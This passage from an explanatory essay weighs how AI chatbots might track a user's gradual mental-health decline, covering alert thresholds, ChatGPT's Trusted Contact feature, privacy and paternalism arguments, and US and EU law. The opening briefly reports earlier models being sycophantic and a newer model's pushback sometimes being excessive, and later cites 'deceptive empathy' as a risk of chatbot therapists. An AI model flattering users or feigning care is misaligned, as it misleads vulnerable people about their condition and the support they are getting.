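Hanna can't see or correct the reason for a change in the assistant's tone, even though such a change may look like the mildest response. Changing tone is also hard to do well. Anthropic had its models continue old conversations in which earlier versions may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to Haiku's training, which emphasised pushing back, and says the pushback sometimes felt excessive in testing. A model that pushes back more whenever a tracker shows a decline could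 put Hanna off just when she needs support.

Asking the user about an apparent trend gives the assistant new evidence. If she has mentioned poor sleep more often lately, the assistant could say so and ask whether it has got worse. She can then explain that a neighbour is renovating, or that she hasn't slept properly since her separation.

Showing Hanna her record lets her interpret it herself, but a neat graph can make poor estimates look precise. If monthly estimates are typically off by 3.3 points, a line rising from 8 to 13 should have a wide error band. The page should also let her correct entries and see which conversations they came from.

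Using the data only in aggregate avoids bothering anyone with a false alarm, but it doesn't help Hanna this month. It is better suited to deciding whether a new model is safe for people like her.

### How sure a tracker needs to be

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be right and on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the decline is real, b the benefit of responding to a real decline, and c the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile on average if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means:

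p > c / (b + c)

Suppose 10% of users get markedly worse in a given month, and the tracker flags 60% of them and 15% of everyone else. Out of 100 users, it would flag 6 who are getting worse and 13.5 who are not, so 31% of its alarms would be right. Now give the benefit of responding to a moderate decline like Hanna's a value of 5, and make up some costs for a false alarm:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How likely the decline must be |
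|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 | 17% |
| Suggest seeing a doctor | 3 | 38% |
| Alert a friend | 20 | 80% |

If the chance that Hanna's decline is real is 31%, the assistant should ask her a question but not suggest a doctor. Suppose it offers her a short questionnaire that confirms 90% of real declines and wrongly confirms 15% of false ones. A confirming result raises the chance to 73%, which is high enough to suggest a doctor but not to alert a friend.

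For suicide risk, the benefit of a correct alert is far greater. If it is worth 500 on the same scale, alerting a friend is worthwhile once the risk is more than about 4% likely to be real. The hypothetical crisis detector described earlier was right in 12% of its alarms, so it would pass that threshold even before a person reviewed the case. Alerting a friend can therefore be reasonable in a crisis even if it is unjustified for a gradual decline. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but under most plausible values it makes sense to start by asking a question, because that does little harm and helps inform the next decision.

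### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option, introduced in May 2026, that lets adult users choose one adult for ChatGPT to alert. That person must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.

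Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggesting that they check in with the user. The message includes no quotes or details from the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through.

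The human review reduces false alarms but is hard to scale. If 20 million people enrolled and the software had the error rates of the hypothetical crisis detector, reviewers would receive about 227,000 cases a week. At five minutes a case, about 112 reviewers would have to be working at all times. That number would fall to 14 if the software wrongly flagged only 0.01% of users instead of 1%. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so it presumably has few enrolled users or a detector that flags far fewer people.

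The feature would not react to Hanna's rise from 8 to 13, and it probably shouldn't. A friend alerted to a moderate decline would learn something private that Hanna could have shared herself. But Hanna might reasonably want a milder version, in which the chatbot reminds her in March that she named her sister as someone to call when things got difficult.

### Arguments for and against tracking

One argument for tracking is that providers have a duty of care. A company that invites people to discuss their problems, stores what they write and uses it to personalise replies can hardly deny any responsibility for their welfare. Critics can reply that a company has a duty to help only if it is able to. In the LongCounsel-8 tests, every method estimated change less accurately than a rule that assumed no change, and a doctor would have no duty to use a test that poor. But this objection doesn't excuse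 a provider from comparing how groups of users fare with different models, because random errors largely average out in big groups.

The chatbot may also have information that nobody else has, as ChatGPT had about Sophie Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts. It is hard to defend a system that had such information for months and did nothing with it outside the conversation. But some people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and they might stop if it could tell someone.

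Alerts could backfire if they discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and its ordinary replies would lead 50 of them (5%) to get help. If alerts double that rate to 10% but cause 600 of the 1,000 to keep their thoughts to themselves, only 40 people get help. With these figures, alerts lead more people to get help only if more than half still confide. Nobody seems to have measured how chatbot alerts affect either confiding or getting help. Telling users clearly when an alert is possible is more honest, but it may lead more of them to keep quiet.

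The privacy objection applies to the scores as well as the chats. Hanna's provider already stores her messages, but a monthly depression score is a new record that is much easier to search, leak or misuse. An advertiser could use it to target her in her worst months. If her separation ended in a custody dispute, her ex-partner's lawyer might try to obtain the scores. A provider can limit these risks by keeping the scores on Hanna's device, deleting them after a few months and barring their use for advertising or training. Someone who doesn't trust the company to do this still has a good reason to refuse the scoring.

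Tracking can also be paternalistic. If Hanna is getting worse because she has chosen to leave a bad relationship, an assistant that treats her rising score as a problem to fix puts its judgment ahead of hers. Defenders of tracking can reply that asking someone a question doesn't override their judgment, and that a chatbot influences its users whether or not it tracks them. These are good arguments for asking Hanna and showing her the record, but weak ones for secretly changing the chatbot's behaviour or alerting someone she did not choose.

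The last objection is that tracking can create a false sense of care. Researchers at Brown University had psychologists review practice sessions with chatbots acting as therapists, and identified 15 ethical risks in five areas, one of which was "deceptive empathy". In HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026), the lead researcher, Zainab Iftikhar, points out that human therapists answer to governing boards and can be liable for malpractice. If Hanna believes that the chatbot is watching over her, she may take its silence to mean that she is fine. With the tracker in the example above, silence would lower the chance that she is getting markedly worse only from 10% to 5%. A provider can explain this in the settings, but a person who feels that the chatbot cares about her may not take the explanation very seriously.

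### Letting users opt in

Opt-in tracking largely answers the objection about paternalism if Hanna chooses what the tracker follows, what it may do and who can see the results. It also limits the effect on disclosure, since people who don't enrol can confide as before. But it may strengthen the false sense of care, because someone who has signed up for monitoring has more reason to expect it to work.

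It would also miss most of the people in trouble. If 5% of users enrolled and the tracker detected 60% of declines among them, it would catch only 3% of all declines, assuming enrolled users were typical. They might not be, because most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who asked chatbots for advice had told nobody, and such people may have no one they want to name as a contact.

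A person's consent can change with their condition. Hanna might enrol in January, when she is doing fairly well, and turn tracking off in March because she is ashamed of how she feels. ChatGPT's users can remove their trusted contact at any time, and immediate removal is the safer default. If Hanna could agree in advance to a three-day delay, it would protect her from a decision made on one bad night, but it would also keep a contact who had become controlling in place for three more days.

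A reasonable compromise is to offer regular questions and a private record to anyone who wants them, and to send alerts only when there is serious danger and only to contacts the user has chosen. The provider would still need to study outcomes across users who agree to research, since individual tracking would reach few people.

### What the law requires

Laws in California and New York require companies to respond to signs of a crisis, but neither requires them to notice a gradual decline. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts products used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general-purpose chatbot like Hanna's could well fall under it. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content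 that promotes suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying users. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the product gains users, or if the detector becomes more sensitive. It also won't show whether anyone called the helpline.

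A second California law adds protections for children. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators will have to respond to credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, and the response can include telling a parent. They will also have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or trying to diagnose them (except in regulated health products).

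According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to tell parents within 12 hours if a linked account showed a "substantial risk" of harm. That threshold would have identified more children in trouble but also produced more false alarms.

Adam's Law also makes trends harder to detect. It requires operators to turn off memory across conversations for children by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16, and only a parent can turn it back on. An operator that doesn't check users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so Hanna's chatbot might also start without memory. The law allows operators to use a child's information to protect safety, which may permit a separate safety system.

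Another Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, would come closer to a duty that spans conversations. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, after a user's second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would interrupt a dangerous conversation, but it could leave someone alone in a crisis if the review took too long.

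New York law requires anyone offering an "AI companion" to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*, but individuals currently have no right to sue under the law (Mondaq, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

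The definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* could discourage a company from checking on its users. The law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Adding a monthly "How have you been feeling?" to an ordinary assistant would bring it closer to that definition. The law's definition of emotion recognition also explicitly includes text, but the law does not ban the practice.

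The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore exclude analysis of written text from the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but they count typing rhythm as biometric. These rules would cover a tracker that judged Hanna's mood from the sound of her voice, but not one that read her messages. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but requires that people exposed to it be told.

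European data protection law is a much greater obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts information about mental health as health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts can receive the same protection. An estimated PHQ-9 score linked to Hanna's account would almost certainly qualify, even if the estimate were wrong. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, and the most natural one for a consumer chatbot is explicit consent to that specific purpose. Hanna could withdraw her consent at any time, and a European provider that tracked her would have to be prepared to give her a copy of her scores if she asked.

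European law's emergency exception lets a company use health data to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. This probably doesn't cover a user in crisis who is still typing. The exception for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy, and the one for research requires a basis in law and safeguards such as removing names where possible. European law therefore already comes close to requiring that users of an ordinary chatbot opt in before a company tracks them individually.
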